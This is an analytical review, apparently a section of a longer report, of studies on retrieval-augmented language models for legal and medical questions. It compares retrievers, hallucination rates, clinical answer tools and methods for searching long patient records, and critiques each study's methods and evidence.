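Researchers who build their own systems can change one component at a time, which makes it easier to locate the source of an error. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) combined three retrievers with two language models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its 4,876 passages come from a guide to criminal law for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers wrote 100 questions, each based on one passage but avoiding its wording to make the search harder. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

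| Retriever | Labeled passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Switching from either of the other retrievers to Kanon 2 raised correctness by 17 to 20 percentage points, while switching language models changed it by no more than two. GPT-5.2 also gave far fewer ungrounded answers with Kanon 2, which suggests that a poor search can lead a model to add unsupported facts. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal RAG systems can perform.

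Correctness was higher than retrieval accuracy in all six combinations, so retrieval accuracy as measured here isn't a strict ceiling. With OpenAI's retriever, the search found the labeled passage for 52 of the 100 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly, at least 25 of them without that passage. The benchmark labels only one passage per question, and others may contain the same rule. Only four of the 100 answers were ungrounded, so at least 21 of the correct answers given without the labeled passage were supported by other retrieved passages. The rest may have come from Gemini's training. Of the 23 wrong answers, at least 19 were grounded.

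The size of the gap between retrievers may depend on how many passages each one returned (k), which the paper doesn't state. The researchers kept the default settings of LangChain, a programming toolkit whose standard search returns four passages. If they used k = 4, a labeled passage ranked fifth counted as missed. Ten passages of at most 512 tokens each would take up only about 5,000 tokens, a tiny part of either model's window, so a larger k might have recovered some of the missed passages without a new retriever.

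Butler and Butler also founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have published their data and code, so others can check the results. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) independently tested several retrievers on Canadian court decisions and found that Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the general-purpose ones. Kanon 2's lead of more than 30 points may therefore not carry over to other legal collections.

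### When more retrieval seems to hurt

The relevant law is harder to find for questions from the public than for those in a benchmark. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) used 1,039 complaints that Korean citizens had sent to the Ministry of Economy and Finance. For each complaint, they searched 41,389 passages of statutes and decrees by keyword, by meaning and by both together. For 52% to 56% of the complaints, depending on the method, the first 200 results contained none of the provisions the official had cited in reply.

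Kim and Lee attribute this to the gap between everyday language and legal terms. They had also removed complaints that named a law, which would have been easier to search for. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that basic retrievers ranked decisions better when questions were phrased in a lawyer's style than in a layperson's.

A reranker then chose 20 passages for one of two models, GPT-4o or EXAONE 3.5 from the Korean company LG. With retrieval, 12.5% to 13.8% of GPT-4o's answers matched both the official's conclusion and the reasoning, up from 10.4% without it. The standard was demanding because GPT-4o, which also did the grading, had to mark an answer as a match twice, once with each of the two answers shown first. The two grades differed for more than 40% of the answers.

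The search misses many relevant provisions, but Kim and Lee conclude that finding more of them can make answers worse, because the language model performs poorly when given too many documents. They tested this with a statistical model that predicted whether an answer was correct from two measures, recall@200 for the cited provisions and nDCG@20 for the reranker's ordering.

The experiment doesn't support their explanation. Every run with retrieval gave the model 20 passages, so a higher recall@200 gave the reranker more relevant provisions to choose from without lengthening the prompt. Among questions with the same nDCG@20, a high recall@200 could mean that the search found relevant provisions but the reranker left them out, so the model received too little of the right material.

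The statistical evidence is weak too. Kim and Lee ran the analysis for 12 combinations of retriever, reranker and model. Higher recall was associated with significantly fewer correct answers in two of them and had no significant effect in the other ten. In four of those ten, the estimated effect was positive. If recall had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, two or more would be significant about 12% of the time.

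The finding on ranking is more convincing. Better ordering was associated with significantly fewer incorrect answers in eight of the 12 combinations, including all six with GPT-4o. This fits the idea that the choice and order of the 20 passages matter more than how many relevant provisions appear in the top 200.

Kim and Lee also classified 71% to 73% of the causes of GPT-4o's wrong answers as misinterpretation of the law, and only 26% to 28% as retrieval problems. These figures are weak evidence against the view that retrieval limits how accurate the answers can be, because the judge that assigned the labels saw only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved passages. If GPT-4o named the right statute from memory but got its conditions wrong because the text was missing, the judge would probably have labelled this a misinterpretation.

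The retrieval figures make such cases plausible, since on average the 20 passages included less than a third of the provisions that officials had cited. *Legal RAG Bench* provides better evidence on this point, despite Butler and Butler's commercial interest, because they changed the retriever while keeping the questions and language models the same. However, each of their questions could be answered from one passage, whereas the complaints often required applying several provisions to a citizen's circumstances. Misreading the law may well be a bigger problem with the complaints, but Kim and Lee's labels can't show how big.

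### How the choice of search affects hallucinations

Two further studies examined answers claim by claim. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and answers, and a legal expert checked them. Each system combined keyword search or search by meaning with one of four language models.

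Every model in the study received ten passages of 600 tokens each, because the smallest model had a context window of 8,192 tokens. GPT-5 could have taken many more passages.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), the same researchers counted how many of these answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. They then repeated the test on 142 questions written entirely by a legal expert. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

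| Questions and type of claim | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, search by meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark, any hallucinated claim | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Benchmark, contradicted claims only | 10.7% | 5.3% | 16.6% | 20.8% |
| Expert's questions, any hallucinated claim | 22.5% | 18.3% | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| Expert's questions, contradicted claims only | 12.7% | 12.7% | 19.7% | 23.9% |

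On the benchmark's GDPR questions, switching from keyword search to search by meaning raised the share of GPT-5's answers with a hallucinated claim from 20.1% to 36.2%. Missing evidence is a plausible reason, since the passages from keyword search supported 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65% for search by meaning. Das and colleagues also observed that models tended to hallucinate more when they relied more on what they had learned in training.

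This explanation doesn't fit all the results. On the same questions, the older GPT-4 hallucinated in 20.1% of answers with search by meaning and 30.9% with keyword search. For GPT-5, keyword search lost its advantage on the expert's questions. Singh and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in the search results themselves. Search by meaning returned the right part of the GDPR in the top five for 80% of their questions, compared with 68% for keyword search. A keyword search for "Article 6", for example, also returns the many introductory paragraphs of the law that mention it. Neither type of search is reliably better, even for the same law.

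The figures for contradicted claims deserve little weight. Contradicted claims are supposed to be a subset of hallucinated ones, yet on the civil code the table shows more answers with a contradicted claim (16.6%) than with any hallucinated claim (8.3%). The software that labeled the claims also did poorly when checked against an expert's labels for the GDPR. It found one of seven contradicted claims and wrongly flagged almost 40 others as contradicted.

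Most of the affected answers contained only one hallucinated claim, but a lawyer would have to check every claim in an answer to find it. With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained 18 claims on average.

### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes the question itself contains a mistake. One of the benchmark's questions asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Retrieval does little to prevent errors on such questions, because laws seldom list what they don't require. The closest passages will probably concern real duties to make assessments, and a model can easily use them to answer as if the registry requirement existed.

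False premises are a serious problem for some systems but not for all. The legal expert's GDPR questions included 26 with a false premise, and GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on 30.8% of these, about twice the 15.6% for general research questions. But on the civil code, its rates for the two kinds of question were almost the same, at 32.3% and 30.8%. The commercial tools in the 2024 test were most accurate on false-premise questions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, it explained that only intentional action can.

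### Missing decisions in Canadian case law

Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a system loses when its search returns the wrong decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 532 questions based on Canadian court decisions, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Three models then answered each question twice, first with passages only from the decisions that the students and paralegal had used, and then with the passages that the best retriever had found.

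| Model | Claims matching the expert's answer, expert's decisions | Same, retrieved decisions | Grounded claims, expert's decisions | Same, retrieved decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 43% | 78% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 49% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 58% | 42% | 75% | 71% |

Using retrieved decisions lowered the match with the experts' answers by 14 to 16 percentage points, but it lowered grounding by only two to five. A firm that monitored only grounding would have missed most of the decline. Part of that decline may not reflect real errors. Several decisions can support a sound answer, and when experts rechecked the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant decisions that the scoring had counted as irrelevant.

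According to the grounding scores, 20% to 29% of claims are unsupported, but not all of these are hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 unsupported claims from Gemini and found that about 60% were reasonable conclusions from several passages, worded too differently for the software to recognize. The other 40% were hallucinations. In a second sample of 25, from Gemma, the share was 58%. The researchers therefore estimate that 8% to 29% of claims are hallucinations. The lower figure is 40% of the lowest unsupported share, 20%, and is only a rough estimate because the samples were so small.

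A retrieved case can closely match a question but reverse the roles of the people involved. In one search, the question came from someone whose former partner kept entering their house uninvited, even after the police got involved. Two of the retrievers returned a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's home without permission. Both texts concern the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but the murder case has no bearing on how to keep a former partner out.

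The study provides less evidence about authority because its scoring largely ignored the dates of decisions and the rank of the courts. A system that relied on *Hale* could therefore have scored well without finding *Ortiz*.

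## What goes wrong in answering medical questions?

A model can recommend the wrong dose when the search returns a guideline's usual dose but not the exceptions to it. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant how much apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 55 kilograms. The search returns a passage with the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day. But under the US prescribing information, the dose is halved for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, or a high level of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. This patient meets the first two. If the passage with these conditions ranks below the cutoff, the model may recommend twice the correct dose and cite a genuine guideline for it.

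Other gaps in the retrieved sources are just as easy to overlook. A passage that recommends metformin for diabetes may not mention that severe kidney disease rules it out. In 2016, a US expert panel advised people in their sixties to decide with their doctors whether to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, but since 2022 it has advised against starting at 60 or older. A search may find only the early observational studies, which suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protects the heart, and miss a large trial published in 2002 that found more heart disease among women who took the combined form.

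However, language models learn a lot of medicine in training and may produce the apixaban rule without a retrieved passage. Retrieval therefore has to improve on the answer the model would give without it, and in some studies it has made answers worse.

### From search to answer

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of this. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions, each with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts checked the search results, the models' choice of evidence and the final answers.

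The team used MedCPT, the most common retriever in the 29 papers it surveyed. MedCPT searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a collection of teaching articles, and returned 16 passages per question. The team chose this number partly to keep the experts' workload manageable.

Each question had a reference answer, divided into the statements a correct answer must contain, about ten on average. The experts compared each of these essential statements with every passage, which produced 30,800 of the study's 80,502 annotations. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one essential statement, even partly. Despite the large number of annotations, the evidence covers only 200 questions.

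| Search results at k = 16 | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements covered | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results on exam-style questions to the long descriptions of symptoms and medical history in those questions, which can mislead a search. With an average coverage of 33%, at most about a third of the questions can have had all their evidence in the prompt, so R(16) in the earlier formula would be no higher than about 0.33. The experts saw only the top 16 passages, so it is unclear whether the missing facts ranked lower or weren't in the collection.

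The models then had to pick out the useful passages. Of the passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.2% were relevant, and it cited 48.6% of the relevant ones it had received. For Llama, these figures were 43.0% and 27.5%. If the models had picked passages at random, about 22% would have been relevant, so both could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent. But GPT-4o still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, with averages of 2.6 and 1.8 per question. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, because a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

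Both models also cited sources that weren't among the 16 passages they were given. These made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. The researchers searched for them online and couldn't find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's, which often had made-up titles, authors or journals. The sources they couldn't find made up just over 1% of all references from GPT-4o and 29% of those from Llama, the smaller model.

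### Answers that got worse

The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, or 12 fewer answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Experts who rated the same statements agreed only moderately on whether they were true, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each expert rated all four answers to a question, so a strict rater would have marked down answers both with and without retrieval. Still, a difference of 12 answers is small for such a noisy measure.

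The completeness results help explain the decline. The table shows what share of the essential statements the answers covered, depending on what the search had found.

| Did a retrieved passage support the statement? | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes, and the model cited it | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Yes, but the model didn't cite it | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
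| No | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

When the passages didn't support an essential statement, the models were less likely to include it than when they had no passages. Llama's coverage of such statements fell by 6.5 percentage points. About two thirds of the essential statements were unsupported, so these losses outweighed the gains in the first row. Irrelevant passages seem to have lowered g in the earlier formula, the chance of a right answer without the evidence. The first two rows are harder to interpret because a model is more likely to cite a passage for a point that its answer makes.

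Some errors came directly from retrieved passages that didn't fit the question. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a passage written for a different context gave 25 as the upper limit. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as their standard dose. When another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models described the length of the flu season instead of the illness.

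When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character.

### Filtering and rewriting

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. In the first, query rewriting, the model answers the question without sources, and that answer becomes the search query. In the second, filtering, another model removes passages it classifies as irrelevant. The researchers built this filter by training Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' relevance labels.

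The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent. The first figure in each pair is for standard retrieval, and the second is for retrieval with both remedies. The last column is the simple average of the five tests.

| k | MedQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No retrieval | 67.2 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 13.6 | 53.9 |
| 1 | 65.0 / 72.0 | 73.0 / 76.6 | 55.6 / 60.4 | 55.2 / 58.6 | 13.6 / 13.6 | 52.5 / 56.2 |
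| 2 | 65.8 / 70.8 | 72.2 / 78.0 | 54.5 / 57.0 | 56.0 / 60.6 | 16.0 / 17.8 | 52.9 / 56.8 |
| 4 | 65.2 / 71.0 | 74.6 / 78.2 | 58.8 / 62.8 | 59.2 / 63.2 | 12.8 / 16.8 | 54.1 / 58.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 / 72.0 | 73.6 / 79.6 | 58.8 / 62.6 | 56.0 / 63.4 | 16.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 58.9 |
| 16 | 66.0 / 76.2 | 76.4 / 78.6 | 58.3 / 62.8 | 57.8 / 62.2 | 16.2 / 20.6 | 54.9 / 60.1 |
| 32 | 63.6 / 74.0 | 73.8 / 80.0 | 64.2 / 63.1 | 62.0 / 64.8 | 18.0 / 21.8 | 56.3 / 60.7 |

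With standard retrieval, accuracy rose and fell as k grew. On MedQA, it was lower than without retrieval at every k, and on MMLU-Pro it was lower until k = 32. About four in five of the passages are irrelevant, so small differences between tests can determine whether a larger k helps or hurts. Some of the variation is also probably chance. Scores on four of the tests come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 questions each, so a two-point change would be only ten questions. Averaged over the five tests, accuracy tended to rise with k, but it was clearly better than no retrieval only at k = 32.

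With both filtering and rewriting, the average rose at every step. The paper calls the gains from k = 4 onward monotonic, but only MedXpertQA scores rose each time, so "steadier" is a fairer description. At k = 32, the average was 57.4% with filtering alone, 58.7% with rewriting alone and 60.7% with both.

Rewriting seems to help because an answer shares more vocabulary with medical texts than a question does. On MedQA, the filter classified 32% of the passages as relevant with rewritten queries and 13% with the original ones. Filtering then removes many of the irrelevant passages that a larger k brings in. By the experts' labels, 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all relevant ones. If 3.5 of 16 passages were relevant, such a filter would keep about four passages, roughly two of them relevant. It would discard about 11 irrelevant passages, but also one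 that the answer might need.

A query rewritten from the model's first answer repeats any mistake in that answer. If the first answer for the 82-year-old is 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, the new search may return more passages about the standard dose.

GPT-4o had less room to improve. It scored 92.2% on MedQA and 93.0% on MMLU without sources, and standard retrieval lowered both scores at every k. The two remedies together didn't raise those scores either, but on two harder benchmarks, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, they added 3.4 and 6.6 points.

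Both models date from 2024, so the size of these effects may be quite different with current ones. The experts also judged results from only one retriever, MedCPT. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also tried keyword search and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently better.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

Other researchers have found large gains. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) used GPT-4o to write questions from the abstracts of some 8,500 Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence". One question asked whether drugs that prevent clots reduce deaths among people with leg pain from narrowed arteries. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" from memory, but the review had found a 24% lower risk of death.

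| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question only | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| An unrelated abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Top three abstracts from PubMed | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| The abstract behind the question | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The researchers excluded the original review from the PubMed results, so the improvement in the third row came from other papers. Some of these may have been earlier or later versions of the same review, which PubMed lists separately. The last row is an upper limit because GPT-4o wrote each question from the abstract used in that row. The unrelated abstract did little harm, as was the case with random passages in earlier tests.

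GPT-5's results with abstracts are less certain than GPT-4o-mini's because Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. Those questions could show retrieval correcting mistakes but not introducing them. The extrapolation may also be why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini with PubMed abstracts, although it did better in the other three conditions. The questions were probably easier than real ones. When people wrote 75 questions from similar abstracts, GPT-5 answered only 48.7% correctly.

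*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) tested models on PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 questions, each paired with a research abstract that contains the answer. Supplying the abstract raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 43.3% to 74.7%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B's from 40.2% to 58.5%. Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason for the low scores without abstracts. The answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would get about a third right, yet Gemma 3 27B scored 21.2% without abstracts. It may have answered "maybe" too often.

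Making the models reason longer reduced the benefit of the abstract. With the abstract, MedGemma 27B's accuracy peaked at 77.4% but fell to 70.1% when the researchers kept prompting it to reflect until it had written about 1,000 tokens. Without the abstract, the same prompting raised its accuracy to 50.0%. Extra reflection apparently helped the model when it had to rely on memory but led it to abandon correct answers it had taken from the text.

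These PubMedQA results involve no search, because the researchers supplied the right source. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested a complete system, including the search, on two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. Four models answered 85 questions using the top five passages, and two specialists rated the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% of its answers correct, 10.6% wrong and the rest slightly inaccurate. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, but no other model, without the guidelines. Adding them raised its share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 32.9% to 15.3%.

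One of the researchers traced 40 of the four models' 50 wrong answers to retrieval. In some cases, the search had confused surgery on the artery with stent placement, and in others, text extraction had made the needed table unreadable. Only eight errors came from misreading adequate passages, such as getting the age limit for an operation wrong. By the paper's estimate, the five passages took up about 4,000 tokens, so there was plenty of room to try retrieving more.

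### Why the results differ

The cardiology exam study by Tarabanis and colleagues is a useful comparison because it included the same two models as Kim and colleagues' study and used a similar k, up to 15. All 14 of its models did better with retrieval, nine of them significantly. The table compares results for models that appear in more than one study.

| Study | Collection searched | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
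|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kim and colleagues, exam-style questions | PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and more | GPT-4o | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, exam-style questions | PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and more | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Tarabanis and colleagues | 123 cardiology documents | GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Tarabanis and colleagues | 123 cardiology documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% |
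| Wang and Chen | PubMed | GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 79.9% |
| Vach and colleagues | Two German guidelines | GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 57.6% |

The collection is probably a large part of the explanation. A search of 123 cardiology documents can't return irrelevant material such as text about a comic-book villain, and most of its results come from authoritative sources. Vladika and Matthes saw the same contrast when they moved from 8,000 selected abstracts to 10 million. In the cardiology study, each model also rewrote the question before the search, which resembles one of the remedies that worked for Kim and colleagues.

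PubMed is also a vast collection, but searching it helped in Wang and Chen's study. Each of their questions named a treatment and an outcome and asked what the research had found, so a single abstract could answer it. An exam-style case describes a patient at length and may require a diagnosis before anyone knows which treatment to look up. Answering it also requires several facts from different places, which a search is less likely to find together.

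The benefit of retrieval also depends on how well the model can answer without it. GPT-4o-mini could answer little about the German guidelines on its own and gained 38 points with retrieval. DeepSeek R1, the best model in the cardiology study, improved only from 86.9% to 88.1%. Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 without sources answered 79.1% of questions correctly when the underlying review had more than 100 citations, but 59.1% when it had fewer than ten. Retrieval therefore probably helps more on obscure topics than on well-known ones.

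But a weak model doesn't always gain. Llama got worse with retrieval on the exam-style questions, although it had answered fewer than half of them correctly without it. Its large gain in cardiology is partly an artifact, because without passages it tended to choose answer A whatever the question, and retrieval corrected this. The HIV study, in which guideline excerpts slightly lowered the scores, shows that a small, trustworthy collection isn't enough if it doesn't contain the answers.

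### Receiving the new guideline but using only part of it

Even when a model receives the right passage, its answer may not fully reflect it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, 152 of them to doses or schedules. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but only 77.9% included everything that had changed. Faulty answers typically omitted a condition on who should receive a treatment or misstated the strength of the recommendation.

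An incomplete answer can still be safe. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. Telling the small model Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share that were complete.

Zeng and colleagues supplied the new evidence themselves, so a real system would also make search errors. If a search found the new guideline for 80% of questions and the model used it fully in 77.9% of those cases, retrieval would produce answers that fully reflect the guideline for only about 62% of questions.

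### Clinical answer tools in use

Many doctors already use products built on retrieval. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence, a search aid that answers clinical questions with references (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR.

In the largest evaluation with real questions, physicians preferred the specialized tool. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians chose between its answers and those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which could search the web. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%,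 and rated the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat the other two models, and its overall lead was largest on source quality.

However, the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers have no ties to it and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the evaluation, and they took a median of about two minutes per comparison. That is enough time to notice a clear error but hardly enough to discover a contraindication that neither answer mentions.

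*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, had reached the opposite conclusion. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for the clinical reference tool UpToDate, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on simulated health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

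One reviewer of that study's first version accepted that general models may well score highly on benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the design and conclusions (the journal's *Peer Review File*, 2026). Feng and colleagues point out that the study's real questions came from an institution's ChatGPT system and that 12 physicians at one institution graded the answers. OpenEvidence thus did better on questions from its own users, and the general models did better on questions from ChatGPT users. Doctors may send each tool the kind of question it handles well.

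The cardiology study is a smaller but more independent test. OpenEvidence answered 81.3% of the study's exam questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval. GPT-4o with the 123 cardiology documents scored 84.9%, so a small, well-chosen collection was enough to match OpenEvidence on this exam.

A tool can also lack the guidelines of the country where the patient lives. In *Promise or Precaution*, an exploratory study from October 2026, 11 clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but only 73% did well on comprehensiveness. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines more closely than those from elsewhere. The evidence is weak because there were so few raters, but a doctor in Kenya could plausibly receive a well-sourced answer based on American practice.

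None of these evaluations followed patients, so they don't show whether a missing passage has harmed anyone. Spichak notes a general lack of real-world data on whether such tools improve patients' outcomes. Such harm would also be hard to trace. If the 82-year-old bled after taking the full dose of apixaban, her records would contain the prescription and perhaps the assistant's answer, but probably not the passages the search left out.

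## What happens when the source is one patient's long record?

A guideline gives the usual dose of apixaban, but whether the 82-year-old woman should take the drug at all also depends on her own history. Her doctor might ask an assistant that searches the hospital's records, "Has she ever had a serious bleed on a blood thinner?" Suppose her record has several hundred notes, including these five:

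| Date | Note |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Weight 68 kg |
| August 2022 | Bleeding stomach ulcer while taking rivaroxaban, a drug similar to apixaban |
| January 2023 | "No history of bleeding", copied from a note of 2021 |
| June 2025 | Sister had a major bleed on warfarin |
| November 2026 | Weight 55 kg; atrial fibrillation |

The answer is yes, because of the note from 2022. An assistant that received only the notes since 2023 could answer no and cite the copied sentence. A search for "bleeding" would probably find the right note, along with one that contradicts it and one about her sister. Dates also matter for the dose, because she meets two of the conditions for the lower dose at 55 kg but would meet only one at 68 kg.

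When a search misses a passage in a guideline, the model can sometimes fill the gap from its training, but its training taught it nothing about this patient. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions that drew on several notes from real hospital records. The models scored between 1 and 10 out of 100 for correctness without any notes, and between 68 and 76 with all of them.

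A patient's record keeps growing, partly because doctors copy text from one note into the next. Nearly one in five patients arrive at the emergency department with a record of more than 200,000 words, or about 270,000 tokens, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025).

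Matching words can also mislead, because a note may name problems the patient doesn't have. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) gives the example of a patient who "denies chest pain" and whose sister had a heart attack at 45. The software that wrote the first answer key for Stinard's 400-question test attributed a relative's disease to the patient in eight items.

### Five ways to fill the prompt

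The simplest way to shorten a record is to keep only the latest notes. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared this with four alternatives. They used 100 patient timelines consisting of artificial conversations based on real hospital records. The timelines averaged about 30 admissions and 35,000 tokens. Of the 1,000 test questions, 714 had an answer in the timeline and 286 assumed something the timeline didn't support.

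Four small open models answered each question five times, using the full record, the latest admissions, passages retrieved by meaning, facts retrieved by meaning, and a mixture of passages and facts. Another small model had extracted the facts beforehand, up to ten per admission. Every method except the full record was limited to 7,000 tokens, enough for about six average admissions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model marked correct.

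| What the model received | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | GLM-4 9B | Average | Average, unanswerable questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full record | 56.9 | 7.0 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Latest admissions | 40.8 | 56.9 | 35.2 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 30.7 |
| Retrieved passages | 64.3 | 67.4 | 51.5 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 28.7 |
| Retrieved facts | 53.8 | 57.6 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 33.5 |
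| Passages and facts | 65.8 | 66.9 | 54.1 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 30.9 |

Keeping only the latest admissions worked well when the evidence was recent, but poorly when it was old. Qwen3 answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence lay at most two admissions back, but 36.1% when it lay 21 or more back. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 31.7% for Llama, from 83.8% to 39.8% for GLM-4, and from 91.9% to 53.8% for Mistral. With passages and facts instead, Qwen3 answered 61.1% correctly when the evidence lay 21 or more admissions back.

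The size of the fall is uncertain because the scores for the most recent evidence are consistent with a group of only 37 questions. Accuracy with retrieved passages also declined with distance for three of the models. Only Llama's accuracy declined significantly more steeply with the latest admissions than with retrieved passages.

It is also odd that 32% to 54% of the models' answers to questions about the oldest evidence counted as correct, since a prompt with about six admissions would seldom include one from 21 admissions back. Later admissions may have repeated some of the facts, and the models could have guessed others. One question asks why doctors withheld Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a procedure. The expected answer is the risk of bleeding, which a model could give without reading the record.

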